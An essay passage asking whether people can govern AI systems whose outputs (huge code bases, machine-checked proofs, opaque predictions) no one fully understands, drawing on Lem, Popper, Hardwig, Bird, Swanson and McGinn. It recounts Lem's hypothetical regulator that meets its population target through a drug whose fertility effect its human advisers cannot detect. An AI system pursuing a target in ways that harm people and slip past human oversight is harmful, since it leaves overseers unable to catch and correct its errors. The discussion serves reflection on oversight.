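# Can Humans Govern AI Systems That Produce Knowledge No One Can Fully Understand?

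## What does it mean to govern something no one can fully understand?

Artificial intelligence systems now produce more software, mathematical proofs and scientific predictions than people can read, sometimes in forms that people cannot follow. Whether anyone can still govern such systems is a question both for the engineers who build the checks and for philosophers and political theorists, who were asking versions of it about experts and ministries long before computers. In 2026, AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 372 open problems in the results that OpenAI released on a single day that October (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture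 about the prime numbers, that consists of 17 million lines of computer code (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Governing a system means setting its aims, detecting its errors, being able to stop or correct it, and answering for what it does. "Oversight", the word AI researchers use most, covers only watching and judging the system.

A patient who agrees to a knee replacement governs her surgeon in all four ways, and each takes a different amount of knowledge. She needs almost none to set the aim, which is to climb stairs without pain. Detecting errors takes more. She can tell if the knee still hurts months later, but she needs an X-ray and a second surgeon to find out whether the first surgeon set the joint a few degrees off or, harder still, whether a different operation would have served her better. Stopping the operation takes hardly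 any knowledge, but she has to refuse consent before the anaesthetic takes effect. She can hold the surgeon responsible without knowing any anatomy, as long as someone keeps a record of the operation and someone else can understand it.

Ignorance therefore weakens some parts of control more than others. It does the most damage to error detection, which weakens the other parts too, because the right to stop something is of little use to a person who cannot tell when to stop it. A minister, for example, can halt a programme at any time but will often learn from a newspaper that it has failed.

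### Too much, too long, too strange

People fail to understand an output for different reasons, which call for different remedies. There may be too much of it. A specialist could probably understand most of the papers in OpenAI's release individually, but no specialist could work through them all. More readers and better sorting would help.

A single item may also be too long for anyone to read in full, but that doesn't necessarily mean people don't understand the result. Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody is going to read all of it. Number theorists lost no understanding, though, because they have known Andrew Wiles's argument since he proved the theorem in the 1990s.

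Output that rests on concepts people lack poses a harder problem than volume or length, which are difficult because people lack time. An eighteenth-century physician could read every page of a modern paper on gene regulation in an afternoon and learn nothing. Neither a thousand more physicians nor a shorter paper would have helped him, because he lacked the concepts to understand it. A single result can pose more than one of these problems. The Riemann proof is enormously long and also contains new ideas that mathematicians have yet to explain.

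People may also want different things from a result. Verification establishes that it is correct, while understanding means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, use it elsewhere and notice when it fails. People can have either one without the other. The Lean and Mathlib communities (who maintain Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs, and its library of mathematics) certified the Riemann proof within a day of its release, and in the same statement looked forward to explaining it. Mathematicians followed Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem and accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

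Deciding how to use knowledge is separate from verifying or understanding it. A chemist may have verified a new route to a nerve agent and understood every step, but would still have to decide whether to publish it.

An answer that works for one combination of these can be useless for another. Mechanical checking nearly removes length as an obstacle to verification, because a program can check every step of a long proof, but it doesn't help people understand the proof. It helps with a large volume of results only to the extent that a machine can check them. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates, the material a computer needs to confirm a proof, for just 42 percent of the problems in OpenAI's release. A sales forecast or a diagnosis has no such certificate. Some decisions can be made well without understanding. A regulator can sensibly license a drug based on trials without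 knowing how it works, because everyone agrees on what recovery looks like. But if an AI system proposed an economic plan in terms that no legislator could restate, a trial would not help much, because the legislators could not say what outcome to test for.

### Lem's black box

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described much of this problem in 1964 in *Summa Technologiae*, a long treatise on the future of technology. Lem himself said the book "sank without a trace", as the science writer Lee Billings recounts in *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014). The first complete English translation, by Joanna Zylinska, came out only in 2013.

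Lem began with volume, treating science as a channel that carries information from the world to civilization. The channel's capacity depends on the number of scientists, which on his figures doubled every ten years, while the number of discoveries doubled only every thirty. Sooner or later a planet runs out of people to recruit. Lem called this point the "information barrier", or the "megabyte bomb", and he expected the growth curve to bend thirty to seventy years after he wrote, between about 1994 and 2034. He thought an army of artificial researchers would delay the crisis but not end it. Lem was concerned with a shortage of people to do the research. AI systems have eased that shortage, but people to read and check the results are now scarce.

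One way past the barrier was a machine more intelligent than its builder, an idea that Lem credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. But a designer who writes the machine's whole program in advance also fixes the limits of its intelligence. Lem's solution was to give up on the design. People could build a regulator from parts they did not understand and judge it by its output. He compared this to a man jumping over a ditch, who lands on the other side even though he could not write down the difficult mechanics problem his brain solves.

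Engineers call such a device a black box because they know its inputs and outputs but not what happens between them. Lem saw that ordinary technology was already partly like this. No living person understood every device in an industrial society, although society as a whole did, because somebody understood each one. Lem thought cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, could in theory go further and produce things "the structure of which will not be understood by anyone". He looked for candidates in biochemistry and living cells. The neural networks behind today's AI are software, but his description still fits them fairly well. Their makers can inspect every number in a network, but nobody can tell from those numbers how it gets from a question to its answer.

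Lem then asked what would happen if black boxes ran an economy. The management theorist Stafford Beer had proposed a self-regulating steel mill with a board of owners above it to make general decisions. But Lem argued that a regulator optimizing the mill will at some point cut pay or lay off workers, and that these are moral decisions even if the owners never discuss them. The mill no longer regulates itself if the regulator must refer every such decision to the board, but if the regulator can act alone, it will affect people's lives in ways its designers did not foresee.

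Lem next considers a regulator for a whole country, with two safeguards. The regulator must publish every change before making it, and a human advisory body can block any change. Suppose population growth threatens the standard of living, and the regulator plans to add a harmless chemical to the drinking water that makes conception less likely. The safeguards work in this case because the advisers see the plan and block it. Lem expected few cases to be that clear. Usually the advisers would not know whether to intervene, and if they blocked every change they had doubts about, the country would have no working regulator and would slide into chaos.

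He made the point with a second, stranger plan. The regulator detects a correlation between the use of a tooth decay medicine and slower population growth, and reports it to the advisers. They test the medicine on animals, find no effect on fertility, and let its use spread. But the medicine causes a genetic mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, caused by a baldness drug that the laboratory animals were not given. The regulator has concealed nothing, because it has no information about genes, only a correlation that serves its target. The rule that it must publish its plans therefore reveals nothing useful.

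Three of the four parts of governing work reasonably well in this story. People chose the aim, they can stop the system, and a body of advisers can take the blame. Only error detection has failed, but that makes the power to stop the system useless, because no one can tell when to use it.

Lem concluded that societies should not have ruling machines, partly for reasons unrelated to error. He argued that people want to know about the system they live in, not just their own place in it, and that a society's goals change, so a regulator that matched them at the start may later work against them. He accepted cybernetic regulators for single economic or administrative tasks, and black boxes as models for scientists to experiment on, but held that the decision "should always remain in human hands". This is sensible, but it does not fully address his own example, because the decision about the tooth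 medicine was in human hands.

Billings takes a different lesson from the book, the paradox that people can keep control of their fate only by yielding their agency to minds far more powerful than their own. That reading fits what Lem writes about the information barrier, but it contradicts what he writes about ruling machines in the same chapter.

### Control without comprehension

Those two readings of Lem are close to the two positions people now take on AI. One is that nobody can control what they do not understand. The Association for Human Mathematics takes this position in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The association argues that "no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for" the proof, or even to understand it, and that this way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work.

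A person who cannot follow a result can report that it passed a check, but cannot explain it or say where it will stop holding. She must also trust the machine's owner about the next result. This shifts power to the owner without anyone deciding that it should, which is why the association calls for democratic oversight of AI companies.

The association also complained that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, but the Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification the next day. They took responsibility for the claim that the proof is sound without professing to understand it. This suggests that people can take responsibility for correctness without understanding, at least where a mechanical check exists. The democratic oversight that the association wants would fall to voters and legislators, very few of whom could read a number theory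 proof of any length. The association's position is consistent, since they would oversee a company rather than a theorem, but it does concede that people can govern some things from outside.

The opposite position is that people have always controlled things they do not understand. Lem gives the best example, the human body, which everyone controls without knowing what the nerves are doing. Surgeons operated under ether from the 1840s without knowing why it worked. Some software teams already work this way on purpose. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. In this view, requiring understanding everywhere would have closed most hospitals, and understanding is one means of control among several,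 along with testing, comparison with rivals and starting small.

These precedents are weaker than they look. Somebody understands the lift, even if the passenger does not. Nobody designed the body, but natural selection tested it over billions of years, as Lem himself objected. Even so, people control their bodies only partly, since they can raise an arm at will but cannot halt a tumour. Code that an AI system wrote last night has no such history of testing, and possibly nobody knows how it works. InfoQ also noted that Anthropic's own team described a control that it does not yet have.

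Much of the disagreement comes from the word "comprehend". If it means following every step, the first position is false for every patient and parliament. If it means knowing enough to notice harm in time, most people in the second camp would accept that position, and the disagreement becomes a practical one about whether outsiders can learn that much without learning the rest. Lem's advisers could have done so. Sorting birth records by the medicines each family had taken would have exposed the tooth medicine, and nobody on the board would have needed to know any genetics to read the results. But somebody would have had to think of sorting the records that way, out of millions of possible ways.

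## Can there be knowledge that no human mind holds?

In Lem's story, the evidence against the tooth medicine was in filing cabinets, but most people would say nobody in the country knew what the medicine was doing. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge can exist on paper or in a machine without being in anyone's head.

The usual view is that there cannot be knowledge that no human mind holds. Most philosophers have treated knowledge as justified true belief, as Faulkner notes in *Collective and extended knowledge* (2022), and a belief needs a believer. If they are right, nothing an AI system produces is knowledge until some person believes it for good reasons. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought this whole approach was a mistake.

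### Popper's unread books

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), Popper distinguished three worlds: physical objects, mental states, and the contents of thought. The third world includes theories, problems and arguments, as well as the contents of journals and libraries. A physicist's confidence in an equation belongs to the second world, while the equation and everything that follows from it belong to the third. Two theories can contradict each other even if nobody has noticed. Popper held that scientific knowledge belongs to the third world and is therefore "knowledge without a knower".

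He supported this with two thought experiments. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but the libraries and people's ability to learn from them survive. After much suffering, civilization gets going again. In the second, the catastrophe destroys the libraries too, and civilization does not return for many millennia. The survivors have lost the same memories in both cases, so Popper attributed the difference to the third world.

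Popper's experiments show that books matter, but a critic can accept this and reply that a library holds only the means of gaining knowledge. Popper knew this objection, and reported that most of his opponents saw books as tools for producing mental states in readers. His first experiment does not refute them, because the ability to learn survives along with the books. If the survivors could not read, and nobody ever deciphered the script, the libraries would be of little use. Popper partly conceded the point. He required that somebody could in principle understand a book for it to contain knowledge, even if that somebody was a visitor from space who arrived after humanity had died out. This potential to be understood is close to what the critic calls a means of gaining knowledge.

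Popper had a better argument, about correctness. He imagined a computer that prints tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the tables, find them too cumbersome to use, and many of the figures go unread for as long as people exist. Each figure is still right or wrong. Something similar happened with pi. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimal places that he had worked out by hand, and they were wrong from the 528th onward. Nobody noticed until the 1940s, and seventy years of people believing Shanks did nothing to correct the digits. The consequences of an idea don't depend on anyone's opinion either. People invented the counting numbers, Popper argued, but did not choose which of them would be prime. (The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom he cited, wrote about institutions that likewise arose without a plan.)

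This establishes less than Popper wanted. Philosophers who think knowledge needs a believer can agree that an unread figure is correct and call it a truth that nobody knows. Popper's third world also contains false theories, so Shanks's wrong digits belong in it as much as his right ones. That is a strange use of the word "knowledge", but Popper said that whether he was entitled to it was "of no interest". He cared more about how science grows. People start from a problem, propose a tentative theory, remove its errors through criticism or experiment, and end up with new problems. This process depends on writing theories down so that other people can criticize them.

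### Ninety-nine authors

Unlike Popper's unread tables, some scientific results have many authors, none of whom could defend the whole result. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) uses the example of a particle physics paper about how often a beam of light produces charmed particles, which are rare and short-lived. The paper was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors.

Making and improving the equipment for the experiment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then divided up more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events, and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on its share, roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All were experimentalists, so none could have made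 the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. One of the authors expected a better technique to replace theirs within three years, so doing the work alone would have been pointless even for a physicist who lived long enough to finish it.

Hardwig reduced the situation to a chain of five people, in which the letters m to p stand for claims:

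- A knows m, and B knows n.
- C takes m from A, and knows that if m is true, then o is true.
- D takes n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p.
- E takes p from D.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p, so it is unclear who, if anyone, knows it. One could say that nobody does, but then much of modern science isn't knowledge, and Hardwig declined to defend that position. Perhaps D and E do know p, in which case a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or perhaps the five know it together although none of them knows it alone, and they should say "we know" instead of "I know". Hardwig thought group knowledge might be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires evidence and understanding, although it means the knower is a group rather than a person.

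*Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that the choice is less stark because an individual can rely on a group's belief just as she relies on an expert's. That seems right, but she still lacks the evidence, so this is mostly Hardwig's first option with a group in place of the expert.

Either option suits the physicists better than it suits an AI system. Hardwig insisted that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and in the charm experiment it does. Each physicist is ignorant of parts of the work because they divided the labour, but if all 99 authors were in one room, somebody could answer almost any question about how they did it. There may be no such person behind a neural network's prediction, because the last person in the chain relies on the network, and its engineers cannot say how it reached the answer.

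### A result everyone has forgotten

The philosopher Alexander Bird went further than Hardwig and removed individual minds from the definition. He argued in *When is There a Group that Knows?* (2014) that scientific knowledge is a state of a social entity. In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich defends a reconstruction of Bird's account by one of its critics, Jennifer Lackey. Under this reconstruction, a community knows something if it is true, the relevant members have access to it, and the community meets three further conditions: it produces statements, it has ways of making those statements more likely to be true, such as peer review, and it uses them in its actions or further thinking. None of these conditions requires any particular person to believe the result.

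Bird illustrated this with two invented scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery, tells no one and dies. Dr N publishes hers in a reputable journal and dies, and then everyone forgets it. No living scientist knows either result, but Bird held that science knows Dr N's and not Dr Q's. He also argued that everyone can know something without society knowing it. His example, according to a review of his book *Knowing Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, was the emperor's new clothes.

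Lackey argues in several ways that knowledge needs a knower in the ordinary sense. If a community knows something, it should be rational for the community to act on it. But a community acts through its members, and if they approve a drug whose safety depends on Dr N's result, which none of them remembers, they are lucky rather than rational. And if scientists came to believe the opposite of Dr N's result, taught it and approved drugs because of it, it would be odd to say that their community knew the correct result all along. Lackey compares the forgotten paper to an unopened letter on someone's desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. The recipient is in a position to know about the crime, but doesn't yet know about it.

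Povich replies that Lackey's drug approvers act in accordance with Dr N's result but do not act on it. This would be irrational in an individual too, so it doesn't show that the community lacks the knowledge. He suggests that the published paper undermines the belief of the scientists who think the opposite, rather than their belief undermining the paper. He also rejects the comparison with a letter, arguing that a journal is more like a memory, since people know many things they are not thinking about.

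Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas are a good test case because he was almost a real Dr N for some years. He published in 1866, in a journal that went to more than a hundred libraries and institutions, and died in 1884. Botanists rediscovered his work in 1900. Bird's account seems to imply that biology knew the laws of inheritance in 1890, but few biologists would say so. The comparison with memory seems to fail here, because a person who knows her old address can usually recall it when she needs it. Biologists spent decades looking for an account of inheritance without finding the one in their libraries.

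Much depends, then, on what counts as access. Anyone who asked for Mendel's paper could have read it, but hardly anyone working on inheritance had a reason to ask. Sometimes even a document's survival is in doubt. The information scientist David Bawden described a case in which an important piece of information was found only in an outdated reference book that was still available largely by chance.

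Other philosophers have sought a position between Bird's and Lackey's. *Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* accepts that some group knowledge is more than the sum of what the members know, but holds that it still depends on facts about them. Hiller and Randall, in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and 'Epistemic Explosion'* (2023), allow a group's knowledge to be held partly in a notebook or a computer rather than in its members' minds. Their version leaves the most room for AI, though the group still consists of people and has its own purposes.

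### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for answers that were contained in published work but that nobody knew. In 1986 he called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers tighten until the blood stops flowing.

Some medical researchers had found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red blood cells more flexible. Others had reported that patients with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second and found no citations connecting them. From the published findings alone, he inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no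 one had proposed in print.

The method applies to any two fields in which one shows that A affects B and the other that B affects C. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven examples from ten years of searching, including a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine. They cited Popper and described objective knowledge as a territory that can contain things unknown to anyone. They aimed to draw attention to a link that might be worth investigating, not to prove it. That caution was justified, because the fish oil argument is only suggestive. The oil could thin a patient's blood and still do nothing for arteries that close for some other reason.

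The first trial was encouraging. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their fingers in water and timed how long it took for an attack to begin. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 minutes to 46. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cooling failed to trigger an attack at one of the later visits in five of eleven on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The team had first reported the trial in 1988, and Swanson wrote to the journal that had published his 1987 paper to say that the trial supported his main point.

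These are small numbers, and later evidence did not settle the question. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled the randomized trials of each alternative treatment, including three of essential fatty acids, the family that includes fish oil's active ingredients. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, but most of the trials were old and of poor quality, and it found the literature on supplements inconclusive. Fish oil may help some patients, but more than twenty years after Swanson's proposal, doctors did not know whether it does.

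So in 1985, the libraries contained a good reason to run a trial of fish oil. Popper could call that objective knowledge, since his term covers conjectures. But nobody could have told a patient that fish oil works, not even a reader who had memorized all 59 articles.

A search for links like Swanson's also turns up many other candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a computer to rank possible links to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate connections, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. The paper warns against treating Swanson's findings as the correct answers, so a low rank is only weak evidence against fish oil. Swanson and Smalheiser had expected a large number of candidates, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of papers. Swanson's main contribution was to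 pick one that was worth a doctor's time.

### Does the output of an AI system count?

The writer David Weinberger gave the best-known argument that there can be. In *Alien knowledge* (2017), he described machines that draw conclusions from models they have built themselves, and that can be more accurate than people while working in ways people cannot follow. Clark's *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (2017) quotes the passage in which Weinberger calls the computer's kind of justification "alien" because it has so little in common with the human kind. Weinberger added that being alien doesn't make it wrong, and that a model with no need to be simple enough for people might even be closer to the truth. In *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), he wrote that accepting such knowledge requires people to give up their insistence on always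 understanding how things happen.

A machine's conclusion can be true even if people cannot follow how the machine reached it, but it can also be wrong, and Weinberger gave examples. One system that assessed people up for bail released hardened white criminals while keeping black defendants with shorter records in jail. Another, which the CIA used to choose targets for drone strikes, initially picked out a well-known Al Jazeera journalist because its designers had trained it on a tiny set of known terrorists.

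It is also doubtful that what goes on inside the machine is a justification. The calculations in a neural network cause its answer, but that doesn't make them a good reason to believe it. The workings of a stopped clock also cause its reading, but they give no reason to believe it, even when it happens to be correct. People believe a thermometer because it has agreed with other thermometers, though few people could explain its electronics. If they come to trust a network for the same sort of reason, they hold the justification themselves, and it is an ordinary one, even though the network's process is alien. Whether a good record is enough to justify that trust is a further question.

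A good record is hard to define for some kinds of output. *Knowledge without a Knower?* (Thellefsen and Friedman, 2026) criticizes AI systems that treat classification as a problem of statistical optimization. It argues that categories get their meaning from the communities that use them and from those communities' histories, so designers should start by studying a community's practices. For example, American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A system trained on psychiatric journals from 1970 could have reproduced their categories perfectly, and testing it against those journals would not have revealed a problem. This objection is strong against machine-written reference works and diagnostic labels, but much weaker against proofs, because mathematicians already agree on what a proof has to do.

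A more general reply to Weinberger is that AI output is only conjecture until somebody tests it. Popper would have agreed, but he counted conjectures as knowledge. His third world is full of them, and he had already included a book written by a computer. Even output that uses concepts people lack might qualify, provided that somebody, not necessarily a human, could in principle decipher it.

This makes Popper's category too broad to be of much help. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", a library contains every possible book of a certain length, including a correct account of Raynaud's syndrome and a great many incorrect ones. A reader could understand any of these accounts, so they all seem to meet Popper's condition, but the library is useless to her because she cannot tell which to believe. An AI system is far more selective, but if it produces a thousand plausible drug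 candidates of which six work, its users have a milder form of the same problem.

Bird's account handles this better, because it requires some way of filtering for truth. By that standard, the Riemann proof became part of mathematical knowledge when Lean accepted it, unless one holds that a proof nobody has read is not a proof. A chatbot's answer about a rash has usually passed through no filter beyond its training. Bird also required that a community's statements feed into its actions, but they can do so before they pass the filter. For example, a company can put an AI system's forecast into its budget on the day it arrives, before anyone has checked it.

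### Who vouches for it?

If knowledge can be objective, tests of it can be too. A regulator could publish a test, let anyone run it, and accept whatever passes, no matter who or what produced it. The owner of the AI system would have no special authority over the outcome. The man who caught Shanks's mistake had calculated pi with a different formula, and he could do that without judging whether Shanks was trustworthy.

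If knowledge needs a knower, some person has to vouch for each result that society acts on, and she needs evidence to do so. Outsiders must then decide whether to believe her. Hardwig thought that a layman who overrules an expert on the substance of a question is irrational, but that he can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for her colleagues. Such doubts matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. Where nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning and no good test exists, everyone is in the layman's position. A company that vouches for its own system's results has an obvious stake in the answer.

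Tests help detect errors, but a person still has to be responsible for the decision, and that person may have almost no evidence to base it on. Povich imagines an automated system that searches old publications for sound statistics, to show that a community can act on a result nobody remembers. The system finds Dr N's forgotten paper and passes the result to a second system, which recommends developing a drug, and a member of the community clicks a button to approve it. Povich concludes that the community has acted on its knowledge. He may be right, but if the drug injures people, they will ask who decided that the result was sound, and the only person involved clicked a button. She could have honestly vouched for the drug without knowing that Dr N existed, if she had seen the results of a proper trial or good evidence that the first system rarely accepts false results.

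## Where do the limits of human understanding lie?

The person who clicked a button to approve Dr N's drug could have read the forgotten paper in an afternoon, but not everything the automated system searched to find it. Neuroscientists have tried to measure how slowly people take in information.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits are enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024. The paper works out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

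An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters per word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If she were equally likely to press any of 32 keys, each keystroke would carry five bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. This gives

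2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Speaking at the pace recommended for presentations comes to about 13 bits per second by the same method. Slow fingers and mouths probably don't explain these low rates, because people do no better when they only have to look and remember. A champion at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18, and the record holder for memorizing binary digits about 5. The eyes alone gather more than a billion bits per second, so people use about one bit in every hundred million.

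The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from 5 to 50 bits per second and includes 39 for speech in 17 languages, three times the figure above. Part of that gap probably comes from how much predictability each estimate allows for. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the limit does not apply to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument for the estimate was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

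The rate also doesn't measure how much a person understands. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when the speaker and listener already share a language and a history. A number theorist who tells a colleague that a new proof follows Wiles's has transmitted perhaps 30 bits, but the colleague now knows the outline of more than a hundred pages.

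There is no such shortcut for unfamiliar material. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so someone who spent a 40-year career only reading would get through about 1.1 billion words. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years would take in less than four gigabytes.

### Chunks, notation and paper

People can keep only a few items in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and later estimates suggest perhaps four. But the more a person has learned, the more each item can hold. A child sees 106617891914 as twelve digits, while a historian can see the dates 1066, 1789 and 1914. Psychologists call these larger items chunks. Chess masters can glance at a position from a real game and put most of the pieces back from memory, because they see familiar groups where a novice sees separate pieces.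 They lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

Mathematical notation makes chunks that people can write down and share. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, trace the practice back 3,000 years to place notation, which lets seven digits stand for a million strokes. Definitions can also build on other definitions. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) gives an example from Lean, which defines powers using multiplication and multiplication using addition. People can still read 7<sup>5</sup> without picturing 16,807 strokes.

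Aksenov and colleagues took the entries in Lean's library, Mathlib, and replaced every defined term with its definition until only primitive symbols remained. Each layer of definitions roughly doubled the expanded length, but the entries as written were about the same length regardless of how many layers they had. The longest expansion had about 10<sup>104</sup> symbols. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can hold about 10<sup>90</sup> bits of information. Nobody could ever write that entry out in full, but mathematicians can still use it in its ordinary form.

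Words and paper also help people remember. Xie and Alanwar describe research on the Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has no exact number words. The Pirahã can match a large set of objects one for one, but they make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) adds computers and other people to these aids. With their help, scientists can model the climate, which none of them could do in their head.

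These aids do not make reading or learning any faster. A notebook can store a proof, but someone still has to read it, and a chunk is only useful to people who have spent time learning it. The eighteenth-century physician could have learned the concepts behind gene regulation in a few years at a modern medical school, so his problem was a shortage of time. Some philosophers think there are other concepts that no amount of schooling could teach.

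### Are some ideas closed to people for good?

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn argued that a monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. Human minds are also products of biology, he argued, so it would be surprising if they could understand everything. He used the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not.

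McGinn's own candidate for a mystery was how the brain produces consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thought people could never form a concept of that property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain, and he argued that studying the brain would not reveal the link either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed more generally that the structure of any finite mind rules out some thoughts. If he was right, AI systems have their own limits on what they can think.

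The comparison with animals makes it plausible that some ideas are closed to people, but it doesn't show that any are, or which ones. People cannot see or picture an electron any better than monkeys can, and to discover it they needed writing, mathematics and laboratories, which monkeys don't have. Philosophers have also misjudged the limits of understanding before. John Locke thought people could never have a true science of matter, because perception limited the ideas they could form. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

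Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two conditions. People might be unable to produce the true theory of something, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics seems to be an example of the second. Physicists use its equations to predict how particles behave, although a particle that is in two places at once is very hard to make sense of intuitively. McGinn's evidence is mostly that consciousness baffles people, but bafflement did not stop physicists from developing quantum mechanics. Vlerick and Boudry admit that this defeats his argument without disproving his conclusion.

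Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn and his allies are considering only a single, unaided brain. People have already gone far beyond that with instruments, mathematics, computers and each other, and they can keep combining these aids in new ways. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should therefore show that no possible combination would help solve it. That is a lot to ask, since nobody can survey every combination, and McGinn could just as fairly ask for proof that one of them will work. Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to slow down gradually, as each advance takes more effort, than to stop abruptly.

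Their account leaves open the uncomfortable possibility that an AI system could give people a correct theory that none of them can grasp. This would be harder to manage than the example of quantum mechanics suggests. Physicists lack a mental picture of what quantum mechanics describes, but they can still explain why an experiment came out as it did, apply the theory to a new material, and notice when a prediction fails. A legislator could do none of these things with an economic plan that she cannot restate.

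### Universal minds with one lifetime

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no such ideas are closed to people. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes his view that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that humans are universal explainers, an idea with roots in computing. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one fairly simple machine can carry out any calculation that any other computing machine can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks there is a similar threshold for explanation, which people have crossed and monkeys have not. In his view, minds past that threshold differ only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from machines. If he is right, McGinn's progression from rat to monkey to human does not continue beyond humans.

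The argument is stronger for calculation than for explanation. A person with a pencil and enough time could carry out every multiplication in a neural network without understanding any better why its answer was right. Deutsch's claim requires that people can also find the explanation, and nobody has proved that they always can. His word "worth" also makes the claim hard to test, because he could say that anything people failed to understand was not worth understanding.

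Even if he is right, the Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. At ten words a line and normal reading speed, it would take about six years of full-time work to read. Checking formal mathematics is slower than ordinary reading, and at a line a minute, which is still fast, it would take about 140 years. A mathematician who began at 25 would reach only about line five million by retirement, and would have forgotten most of the earlier lines. A hundred mathematicians could divide the proof up and finish in seventeen months, but each would know only a hundredth of it, much like Hardwig's physicists.

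Deutsch could reply that mathematicians should look for a better explanation instead of reading the long proof. This is often good advice, because the number of lines describes only one way of writing the proof, and they may well find definitions that shorten it enormously. But sometimes no shorter explanation exists, and even when one does, they can't infer from universality how long it will take to find, which matters if someone has to act on the result this year.

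### Truths with no short explanation

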